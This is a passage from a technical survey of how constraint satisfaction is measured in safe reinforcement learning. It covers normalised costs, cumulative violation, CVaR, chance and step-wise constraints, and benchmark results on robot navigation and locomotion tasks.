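Dividing an algorithm's cost by the cost of TRPO, which ignores safety, shows how much safer the algorithm is than TRPO, but not whether it meets the budget. The optimistic learner scores 0.125, so its cost is 87.5% lower than TRPO's, but it is still over budget.

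The TRPO cost used for normalisation can also change with the task. Zhao and colleagues replaced stationary hazards with "ghosts" that move towards the robot. They interpreted the resulting fall in most algorithms' normalised costs as resilience to harder constraints, but TRPO's own cost rose for every robot. If TRPO's cost rose from 10 to 40 and a safe algorithm's from 5 to 12, the safe algorithm's normalised cost would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 even though its actual cost had more than doubled. The normalised scores alone therefore do not support that interpretation.

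GUARD caps its reward score at 1, which stops one task from dominating an average but hides any improvement over TRPO. If some rewards are negative, Zhao and colleagues first raise every reward by the size of the lowest one in the experiment, so that none is negative. Suppose TRPO earns 3, algorithm A earns 1, and the worst algorithm earns −1. Adding 1 to every result changes A's score from 0.33 to 0.5. If the worst result were −5, A would score 0.75, so its score depends partly on how badly the worst algorithm did.

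Algorithms that learn from recorded data can also be scored against the returns in their data. Keswani and colleagues scale returns so that the lowest episodic return in the data is 0 and the highest is 1. The highest return may come from an unsafe or unusually lucky episode, in which case even the best safe policy would score below 1. If the data contain only poor behaviour, a good policy can score above 1.

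### CRAX's two measures of training

Final scores leave out training, and the cost rate allows cancellation. Tomilin and colleagues address both problems in CRAX with two measures computed from training curves. Let Ĉ(t) and R̂(t) be the measured cost and reward per episode after t training steps, and let training run from T₀ to T₁. Cumulative violation is

CumViol = ∫ max(Ĉ(t) − d, 0) dt / (d · (T₁ − T₀)),

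where the integral covers the whole of training. It is the average excess as a fraction of the budget. A value of 0 means that the measured cost never exceeded the budget, and 0.5 means that the average excess was half the budget.

This is positive-part violation on a different scale. If all episodes are equally long and the curve is accurate,

CumViol = positive-part violation / (K · d).

The alternating learner has a positive-part violation of 25 over 1,000 episodes, so its CumViol is 25/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.25. The optimal policy has the same cost rate but a CumViol of 0, so CumViol distinguishes the two.

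Like other clipped estimates, CumViol is too high on average for policies close to the budget. With 1,000 simulations per policy in the two-branch example, a learner exactly at the budget would score about 0.04 instead of 0. CRAX's curves have one point per million training steps, so they can also miss shorter swings in cost.

The other measure, reward efficiency, is

RewEff = ∫ R̂(t) dt / (R* · (T₁ − T₀)).

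R* is the highest final reward that any compared method reached on the task, where final reward is the average over the last 10% of a method's curve. Tomilin and colleagues exclude unconstrained PPO from R* because its reward could bring every constrained method's score close to zero. A method that earned nothing for the first half of training and R* for the second half would score 0.5.

If R* were equal to V*, reward efficiency would contain the same information as signed regret:

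Regret(K) = K · V* · (1 − RewEff).

A policy that always chooses B in the two-branch example earns half of V*, so its efficiency is 0.5 and its regret after 1,000 episodes is 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 100. Like signed regret, reward efficiency also has the weakness of counting rewards earned by unsafe policies in full.

### Seven safe algorithms on eight tasks

Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe algorithms, with PPO as a reference, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each algorithm with ten seeds for 500 million steps per run. The cost budget was 25 per episode. An algorithm won a task if it earned the highest reward among those with an average final cost below 25.

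| Algorithm | How it handles cost | Wins out of 24 | Safe results |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the policy is over budget | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Limits each policy update and its expected cost | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and lowering cost | 3 | 58% |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a Lagrange multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 2 | 12% |
| PPOPID | Adjusts a multiplier with a controller that damps swings | 1 | 79% |
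| PPOCost | Subtracts cost from reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the agent's state | 1 | 25% |

No algorithm was best on everything. PPOLag was the most reliably safe but often earned little reward, while P3O was best most often but exceeded the cost budget in more than a quarter of its results. PPO was best on two tasks because its policy happened to stay within the budget on them.

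Both columns use a strict cut-off, so small and large violations count the same. PPOPID was over budget in five of its 24 results, but never by more than about 6%, while one of PPOCost's violations was almost 17 times the budget. On the easiest version of Point Goal, a navigation task, PPOLag won with a reward of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS earned 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and counted as unsafe, but it would have won with a tolerance of 1%.

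Counting wins can also hide the fact that none of the safe policies achieved anything useful. P3O won the hardest version of the six-legged robot's walking task with a reward of only 0.1, while unconstrained PPO earned 15.6.

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how four of the algorithms behaved during training on the easiest level. P3O had the highest mean reward efficiency, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID. It learned faster than both on five of the eight tasks. It also had the highest cumulative violation on all but one of the tasks where any of the four exceeded the budget.

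The most extreme case was Humanoid Velocity, in which a two-legged robot must run below a speed limit. P3O's final cost was 19, within the budget, but its average excess during training was more than the budget itself. If every episode lasted its full 2,000 steps, the run had 250,000 episodes and a positive-part violation of more than 6 million. P3O's final reward was a third lower than PPOLag's, so the extra violations did not lead to a better policy.

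Some of P3O's apparent speed may come from violating the constraints. Without V* and λ*, the duality bound on how much reward the excess cost could add cannot be computed. CumViol and reward efficiency can therefore show that fast learning and violations occurred together, but not how much of the speed came from the violations.

The training measures also distinguish algorithms with similar final results. PPOPID and PPOLag often finished with similar scores, but PPOPID violated the constraint less during training on every task where either violated it, as its designers intended. On two tasks, no method exceeded the budget at any time, and even PPO finished within it. Those tasks are useful for comparing how well the algorithms earn reward, but they provide almost no evidence about how the algorithms handle a constraint.

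### Many short breaches or one long one

Cost rate and cumulative violation use total costs, so neither measures how costs were distributed within an episode. Suppose two robots each run for 1,000 steps and incur a cost of 1 for every step in contact with a hot surface. One touches the surface 25 separate times for one step each, and the other touches it once for 25 consecutive steps. Both have an episodic cost of 25 and a cost rate of 0.025, but the first robot may be unharmed and the second destroyed.

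In CRAX, PPO had almost identical cost rates on two tasks with 1,000-step episodes, but the robot violated the constraints in different ways. On the easiest version of Point Goal, PPO's average cost was 100, and in a recorded episode the robot cut through hazards on its way from one goal to the next. On the hardest version of Point Circle, in which a robot must circle a fixed point, PPO's average cost was 99, and the robot spent an entire recorded episode outside the permitted area.

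In 2024, researchers proposed a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) to capture this difference. It is the length of the longest unbroken series of steps with a cost in each episode, averaged over episodes. The robot that brushes against hazards has an EMCC of 1, and the one that stays in a hazard has an EMCC of 25. In the recorded Point Circle episode, the longest series would be close to 1,000 steps. EMCC separated prolonged violations from occasional ones in the researchers' experiments, which covered both algorithms that learn only from current data and algorithms that reuse old data.

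EMCC cannot replace a measure of total cost. A robot that incurs a cost at every other step for 1,000 steps has a total cost of 500 but an EMCC of 1. EMCC also does not measure the size of each cost or the number of long breaches, so an episode with ten long breaches scores the same as an episode with one breach of the same length.

EMCC is counted in steps, and the length of a step can differ between robots. In CRAX, a step lasts 0.008 seconds for the simple point robot and 0.05 seconds for the four-legged robot, so an EMCC of 25 corresponds to 0.2 seconds for the point robot and 1.25 seconds for the four-legged one. Reporting EMCC in seconds would make the two comparable.

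### Treating the best observed score as the optimum

The best score that any algorithm has reached can be far below V*, which makes it a risky substitute when V* is unknown. In CRAX's main comparison on the easiest version of Point Push, a box-pushing task, FOCOPS had the best safe reward, 64.3. Tomilin and colleagues then varied the algorithms' settings. Lowering one setting, which limits how far PPO-based methods change the policy in each update, raised PPOLag's reward from 25 to 81, with a cost of 24.9, after 300 million training steps, fewer than in the main comparison.

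A learner that averaged a reward of 32 over training would have an efficiency of 0.50 against a reference reward of 64.3, but 0.39 against 81.2. Its apparent shortfall per episode would rise from 32 to 49 with no change in its behaviour. The true optimum may be higher than 81.2. Unconstrained PPO earned only 64.5 on this task with its standard settings, so comparing against its score would not have shown that 64.3 was too low.

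If the best observed policy is safe, its value cannot exceed V*, so using that value in place of V* gives a lower limit on regret. An algorithm's real regret may be much larger, and all the compared algorithms may be equally far from the optimum. The difference in regret between two algorithms is still correct because V* cancels out. The ratio is not correct, and an algorithm that appears to have half as much regret as another can turn out to have nearly the same regret when someone finds a better safe policy.

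If the best observed policy is over budget, regret measured against it is no longer a lower limit on the true regret. In the two-branch example, replacing V* with the optimistic learner's value of 0.2125 would give the optimal safe policy a regret of 12.5 after 1,000 episodes. CRAX's definition of R* does not require the method with the highest final reward to be safe. On the easiest version of Point Circle, P3O had the highest final reward of the four methods in the training comparison, with a cost of 29.

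Finding an upper limit on V* is harder. For any weight λ of zero or more, V* is at most the highest value of

V(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

that any policy can reach. In the two-branch example, a weight of 2 gives an upper limit of 0.3 and a weight of 1 gives exactly 0.2. But the limit is valid only if the maximum is exact, and a deep learning algorithm finds only an approximation.

Repeating training under several budgets gives a rough idea of how much the constraint reduces reward. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Reward fell much more when the budget was cut from 25 to 15 than it rose when the budget was raised from 25 to 35. A concave V*(b) would produce this pattern, but the rewards come from one learner, which may fall further short of the optimum when the budget is tight.

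## What an average cost hides

Final cost, the cost rate and cumulative violation are all computed from an average cost per episode. This average can be within the budget even if some episodes have many times the budgeted cost, because low-cost episodes offset them. Averaging over training runs can hide unsafe runs in the same way.

### Four policies with the same expected cost

The four policies below all have an expected cost of 10, well within a budget of 25. An episode has 1,000 steps, each with a cost of at most 1. The third policy was described earlier.

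| Cost of an episode | Mean cost | Average of the worst 10% | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| 30 in one episode in 3, otherwise 0 | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| 100 in one episode in 10, otherwise 0 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 in one episode in 100, otherwise 0 | 10 | 100 | 1% |

The excess, the cost rate and the positive-part violation are identical for all four policies. The worst policy differs between the last two columns. The second policy exceeds the budget most often, but by only 5. The fourth exceeds it in only 1% of episodes, but in those it incurs a cost at every step.

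### Conditional value at risk

The average of the worst episodes is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, used it to choose investment portfolios. For a tail fraction α, such as 0.1 for the worst 10% of episodes, the definition is

CVaR_α = (1/α) · ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, for u from 1 − α to 1,

where F⁻¹(u) is the lowest cost that at least a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. To estimate it from 100 episodes, an evaluator sorts the costs from lowest to highest and averages the last ten:

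estimated CVaR_0.1 = (Z₍₉₁₎ + Z₍₉₂₎ + … + Z₍₁₀₀₎) / 10.

Some papers label the tail by the fraction of episodes it contains, as here. Others use the confidence level, so "CVaR at 95%" usually means the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes.

If costs are never negative, CVaR is at least the expected cost and at most the expected cost divided by α. The worst 10% can therefore average at most ten times the mean, which happens when all the cost falls within that 10%. The third and fourth policies reach this limit. Because CVaR is itself an average, it is the same for both policies at α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, their CVaRs are 100 and 1,000.

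The CVaR estimate tends to be too low in small samples. For the third policy, the true CVaR_0.1 is 100. A sample of 100 episodes often contains fewer than ten high-cost ones, which lowers the estimate, but having more than ten cannot raise it above 100, so it averages about 88. With 20 episodes it averages about 74, and 12% of the time it is 0. Clipped excesses have the opposite bias and make policies look worse than they are. For the fourth policy, 37% of samples of 100 episodes contain no high-cost episodes, and both the mean and the CVaR estimate are then 0.

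### Worst-decile costs in navigation tasks

In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming measured CVaR for standard algorithms in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. They trained five algorithms that constrain expected cost on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, in which a simple robot must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. They then ran each final policy for 100 episodes, with a new layout each time and the policy's randomness switched off. The budget was 25 and episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. These are the nine combinations they report:

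| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
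| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst 10% of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. However, eight of the nine results also exceed the budget on mean cost, so mean cost alone would have been enough to reject them. For those eight, CVaR only adds a measure of how severe the violations are.

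Only CPO on PointGoal1 meets the budget on average but exceeds it in the worst 10% of episodes. Those episodes have an average cost of 139 and contribute 13.9 of the overall mean of 19, or almost three-quarters of the total cost. The other 90% average about 6. Even this case is not entirely clear, because the mean of 19 is taken over three runs, and individual runs may have exceeded the budget. CPO also earned a return of only 2.9, while the best algorithms on the task earned more than 25.

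Tetteh and Fleming found two more such cases in a second set of experiments, on the PointPush1 task. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76. OQ-SAC, an algorithm they adapted to penalise the predicted tail of the cost, had a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204. They give OQ-SAC's ratio of CVaR to mean as 10.2, slightly above the possible maximum of 10, presumably because of rounding. Nearly all of its cost therefore came from one episode in ten. Both algorithms had a return of about zero, so in all three cases the policy that looked safe on average had learned little of its task.

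Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, trained seven algorithms on five tasks with five seeds each. Of the 175 final policies, 18 (about 10%) met the limit on mean cost but had an estimated CVaR above it. Most combinations of algorithm and task produced no such policies. The 10% figure does not generalize to other tasks, because the researchers replaced the usual costs with one that adds occasional large spikes to a small cost for each action. They also tested each policy on only 20 episodes and computed CVaR from the worst 5%, so each estimate is the cost of a single episode.

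Tetteh and Fleming also tried to bring the tail within budget on PointGoal1 by strengthening the constraint. They tested four approaches:

- putting safety before reward wherever the agent predicts a violation;
- telling the agent how much of its budget is left;
- adjusting the Lagrange multiplier according to the worst recent episodes;
- predicting the whole distribution of future costs and penalising its upper end.

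None of the 17 policies the researchers measured came within the budget. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130. The researchers suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so a penalty on risky places also discourages the robot from doing the task.

### Locomotion and the every-seed rule

The results were very different on four locomotion tasks, in which a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. Each step above the limit has a cost of 1. Tetteh and Fleming call an algorithm safe on a task only if CVaR_0.1 is at most 25 for every seed, so safe runs cannot offset unsafe ones.

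OQ-SAC passed on three of the four tasks. On HalfCheetah, its CVaR was 0 with a return of 2,868, while SAC-Lagrangian had a CVaR of 597. On the fourth task, Walker2d, OQ-SAC's CVaR averaged 10.7 over five seeds, but it failed because one seed had 28.3. PPO-Lagrangian likewise failed on Hopper, where its CVaR averaged 18 but at least one seed was over 25.

The rule is harder to satisfy with more seeds. An algorithm whose runs are tail-safe 80% of the time passes about half the time with three seeds, but only a third of the time with five. SAC-Lagrangian passed on Walker2d with three seeds. OQ-SAC had five, and a random selection of three of them would have had a 40% chance of passing. A fair comparison therefore needs equal numbers of seeds or an estimate of how often runs fail.

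Penalising the tail was not necessary for a safe tail on these tasks. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised mean cost still passed on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks tested, and had a higher return on Hopper (1,246 instead of 877). SAC-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm, also produced a tail-safe policy on each of these tasks when trained with a budget of 10 or 5 instead of 25, although with only one seed. Any policy with an expected cost of 2.5 or less is certain to be tail-safe at 25, because the worst 10% can average at most ten times the mean.

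The researchers link the contrast to how often an episode can be both safe and successful. For the OQ-SAC policies they examined, every HalfCheetah episode and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes were within budget, with typical returns above 2,900. On the navigation task PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were within budget. This explanation is tentative because every task with a controllable tail was a locomotion task and every task without one was a navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

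The estimates are rough because each comes from only ten tail episodes. Most results use three seeds, and some of the supporting experiments use only one. Large gaps, such as 0 against 597, are unlikely to be due to chance, but there is too little data to tell whether a policy with a CVaR of 28.3 really exceeds a limit of 25.

### What each criterion forbids

CVaR is one of several alternatives to expected cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Some limit averages, while others must hold with certainty. In the table, Z is the total cost of one episode. The last column gives the highest expected value a policy can reach in the two-branch example, where d = 0.1 and each episode costs either 0 or 1.

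| Criterion | Requirement | What it forbids | Best value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | C(π) ≤ d | A high average | 0.2 |
| Chance constraint | P(Z > d) ≤ 0.1 | Going over budget in more than 10% of episodes | 0.2 |
| CVaR | CVaR_0.1 ≤ d | A high average in the worst 10% | 0.11 |
| Every episode | P(Z ≤ d) = 1 | Any episode over budget | 0.1 |
| Every step | c ≤ τ at each step, with τ below 1 | Any single unsafe step | 0.1 |

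In the example, the optimal policy under the expected-cost constraint has a CVaR of 1, ten times the budget. To reduce the CVaR to 0.1, the agent may incur a cost in only 1% of episodes, which removes nearly all the benefit of the costly action. However, the limit on CVaR need not equal the limit on the mean. A user might accept a mean of 25 and a CVaR of 50. If the two limits are equal, the limit on the mean is redundant, because CVaR is never below the mean.

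A chance constraint ignores how far an episode exceeds the budget. It is closely related to value at risk, the cost that a given fraction of episodes do not exceed. For the policy that costs 100 in one episode in ten, the value at risk at the 90% level is 0, because 90% of episodes cost nothing. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) consider value at risk particularly useful when there is a clear failure state, such as a collision, and prefer CVaR when the size of the loss matters. CVaR is also stricter, because if the worst 10% of episodes average no more than d, at most 10% of episodes can exceed d.

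Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) deliberately discard the size of a violation in *SteinGate*. Their algorithm divides each episode's cost by the budget and caps the result at 1, so with a budget of 25, costs of 26 and 1,000 count the same. They argue that once an episode is over budget, the exact size of the excess is secondary. That is reasonable for a drone that has run out of battery, but not for a robot touching a hot surface, where 1,000 steps of contact are worse than 26.

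The share of episodes within budget and CVaR can rank trained policies in opposite order. Tetteh and Fleming trained OQ-SAC on versions of PointGoal1 with different numbers of hazards. With two hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget, but CVaR was 116, and the six episodes over budget must have averaged at least 177. With four hazards, only 62% of episodes were within budget, but CVaR was lower, at 82. Each setting had a single seed, so these results don't show how the number of hazards affects safety.

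### Limits on single steps

A budget lets the agent offset a high cost at one step with low costs at others. According to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, this suits quantities such as fuel or total exposure but not local operating limits, such as the torque on a joint. If excessive torque breaks a joint, low torque at later steps does not repair it.

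For such limits, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, add up the violations at individual steps:

step-wise violation = Σ over episodes k and steps h of max(c(s_h,k) − τ, 0).

Here s_h,k is the state at step h of episode k, and τ is the highest cost allowed in any one state. Suppose τ is 0.5 and an episode has three steps with costs of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Its step-wise violation is 0.4, even though its total cost of 1.1 is within a budget of 1.5, or three times τ. Positive-part violation, as defined earlier, prevents offsetting between policies, but unlike step-wise violation, it still allows offsetting between the steps of an episode and between episodes of the same policy.

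The agent has to plan ahead to avoid every unsafe state. A car, for example, may be in its lane but already going too fast for the next bend. Xiong and colleagues call a state potentially unsafe if every available action might eventually lead to an unsafe state, and they find these states by working backwards from the last step. Their algorithm initially treats every state as safe and rules out actions as it learns where they lead, so it makes mistakes early on. The total violation grows with √(S · T), for S states and T steps of experience, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. If the cost of every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed margin, the total violation stops growing, apart from logarithmic terms.

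The safety criterion also changes the comparator for regret. Xiong and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy that never enters an unsafe state. In the two-branch example, a rule against any costly step would lower the comparator's value from 0.2 to 0.1. After 1,000 episodes, always choosing B would then have a regret of 0 instead of 100. Regret figures from papers with different safety criteria are therefore not comparable.

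An expected-cost constraint can guarantee a limit on the chance of any unsafe step, but the guarantee is often very loose. If each unsafe step costs 1, the probability that an episode contains at least one is no higher than the expected cost, as Wachi and colleagues explain. A budget of 0.01 therefore guarantees a probability of at most 1%. But if the robot always stays in a hazard for 25 steps once it enters, this budget allows only one such episode in 2,500, when one in 100 would have been acceptable. With a budget of 25, the bound gives no information, because a probability is never more than 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly shows that a constraint on cumulative cost can imply that the whole episode stays safe with a given probability, but that the two are not equivalent.

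### Why limits on every episode are hard to plan for

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the requirement that the running total of costs stay within the budget throughout every episode. This is the same as keeping every episode's final total within the budget if costs are never negative, but stricter if some are. In their example, a car uses fuel on each road and refuelling counts as a negative cost. A car with a 50-litre tank cannot complete a route that uses 60 litres before reaching a station, even if it would refuel there.

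Under this requirement, the agent must remember the cost it has already incurred. Suppose the first step costs 0 or 1 at random, the second step offers a reward at a cost of 1, and the budget is 1. The agent can safely take the reward when the first cost was 0, but only if it remembers that cost.

Planning also becomes much harder. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, because the knapsack problem is a special case. At each step, the agent either packs an item, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost, or leaves it out. The budget is the knapsack's capacity.

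An expected-cost constraint can make a packing problem easier to solve because it lets some episodes exceed the limit. Suppose the capacity is 10 and the items have weights of 6, 5 and 5 and values of 10, 7 and 7. If every episode must fit, the best choice is the two lighter items, for a value of 14. Finding it means comparing combinations of items, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional item. Under an expected-cost constraint, the agent can take items in order of value per unit of weight. It always packs the heaviest item and adds one of the others with probability 0.8. The expected weight is 10 and the expected value is 15.6, but 80% of the episodes weigh 11, which exceeds the capacity.

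With two or more constraints, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard. Solving an expected-cost problem with a smaller budget is not a reliable workaround. McMahan and Zhu show that if the budget is low enough for the resulting policy to satisfy the stricter requirement, that policy can be arbitrarily far from the best one.

These results concern the worst case, and allowing small constraint violations removes much of the difficulty. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives an efficient algorithm for problems with finitely many states and a fixed number of constraints. Its policy achieves at least the value of the best policy that satisfies the constraints, but may exceed them by a small amount ε. The method covers both chance constraints and limits on every episode. For a chance constraint, the policy exceeds a cost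 of d + ε with probability at most δ + ε, where δ is the permitted probability. With limits on every episode, the best policy never needs to randomise, which is a practical advantage over expected-cost budgets.

### The case for expected cost

According to McMahan, expectation constraints are the only common type for which finding an optimal randomised policy is not NP-hard. This is because expected cost is a weighted sum of the occupancy measure, so a linear program can solve the problem exactly, whereas the tail of the cost distribution is not a function of the occupancy measure.

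Suppose an episode has one state and two steps, and at each step the agent chooses between an action that costs 0 and one that costs 1. One agent tosses a coin to choose its first action and then repeats it, so its episodes cost 0 or 2. Another chooses its first action the same way but then takes the other one, so every episode costs 1. Both agents take each action with probability 0.5 at each step, so their occupancy measures and expected costs are identical, but the worst 10% of episodes average 2 for the first agent and 1 for the second. Chow and colleagues handle CVaR and chance constraints by adding the cost accumulated so far to the agent's state, which makes the problem larger.

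Expected cost also works with ordinary learning methods, because reward minus a fixed λ times cost is just another reward they can maximise. Wachi and colleagues give this as a reason the formulation is popular.

Average cost is also easier to estimate than CVaR_0.1, because it uses every episode, while CVaR_0.1 relies mainly on the worst one in ten. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a limit on the estimation error that depends on α · n, the number of episodes in the tail, rather than n alone. An evaluator who wants 100 tail episodes needs 1,000 episodes for the worst 10% and 10,000 for the worst 1%. Having few tail episodes also makes learning harder. Hou and colleagues note that the signal for improving a policy's CVaR can become noisier in inverse proportion to the tail fraction. The policy also keeps changing during training, so old episodes soon stop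 being representative. Chemingui and colleagues warn that unstable tail estimates can make an algorithm swing between excessive caution and severe failure.

A limit on expected cost partly restricts the tail. If costs are never negative, the fraction of episodes that cost at least z cannot exceed C(π)/z. With an expected cost of 25, at most a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more, and at most 2.5% can cost 1,000 or more. Whether these bounds are strict enough depends on the harm those costs represent.

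The average is the right measure for some harms, such as energy use that a single operator pays for. Expected cost is unsuitable when harm grows faster than the recorded cost, or when one bad episode makes it impossible to continue. A user can sometimes correct for this in the cost function. For example, if one long contact with a hot surface does more damage than many short ones, the user can make the cost per step rise with the length of the contact, as long as the state records that length. The expected cost then reflects the damage, and linear programming still applies.

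Wachi and colleagues point out that stricter criteria usually reduce reward. An improved tail can simply reflect greater caution everywhere. On Hopper, Hou and colleagues measured a CVaR of 0.009 per step for an algorithm that gives extra weight to the worst episodes, against 0.099 for PPO-Lagrangian. But the algorithm's mean cost was lower in nearly the same proportion, at 0.008 against 0.089, and its return was 607 against 3,498. For both algorithms the tail was only slightly worse than the mean, so the mean alone would have shown almost all of the difference in safety.

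### Harms that the cost function leaves out

Every criterion above uses the recorded cost, so none can measure a harm that the cost function omits. In the locomotion tasks, a step above the speed limit has a cost of 1 whether the robot is slightly over the limit or at twice the limit, so most of the information about severity is lost before anyone computes a mean or a CVaR. The same loss occurs in a navigation task that records a gentle touch and a violent crash as one violation each.

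Hou and colleagues trained policies with a cost function that depends on the size of the robot's actions and on whether its sensor readings pass a threshold, instead of Safety-Gymnasium's own costs for events such as entering a hazard. A low CVaR in that experiment is therefore not evidence that the robot avoided the hazards.

An agent that maximises reward also tends to favour actions whose harm the cost function underweights. Suppose that in the two-branch example action A does harm worth 1, but a faulty sensor records a cost of only 0.1. The best policy under the recorded costs always takes A in the costly state and B in the free state. Its recorded expected cost is 0.09, within the budget of 0.1, and no episode has a recorded cost above 0.1. It therefore satisfies the limits on expected cost, CVaR, the chance of exceeding the budget, and the cost of each episode. Its regret is zero because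 the evaluator computes the optimal safe value from the same records. But its true expected harm is 0.9, nine times the budget.

More episodes or more training runs would only confirm the recorded figures. Finding the error requires information from outside the cost function, such as a log of impact forces or an inspection of the robot for damage.
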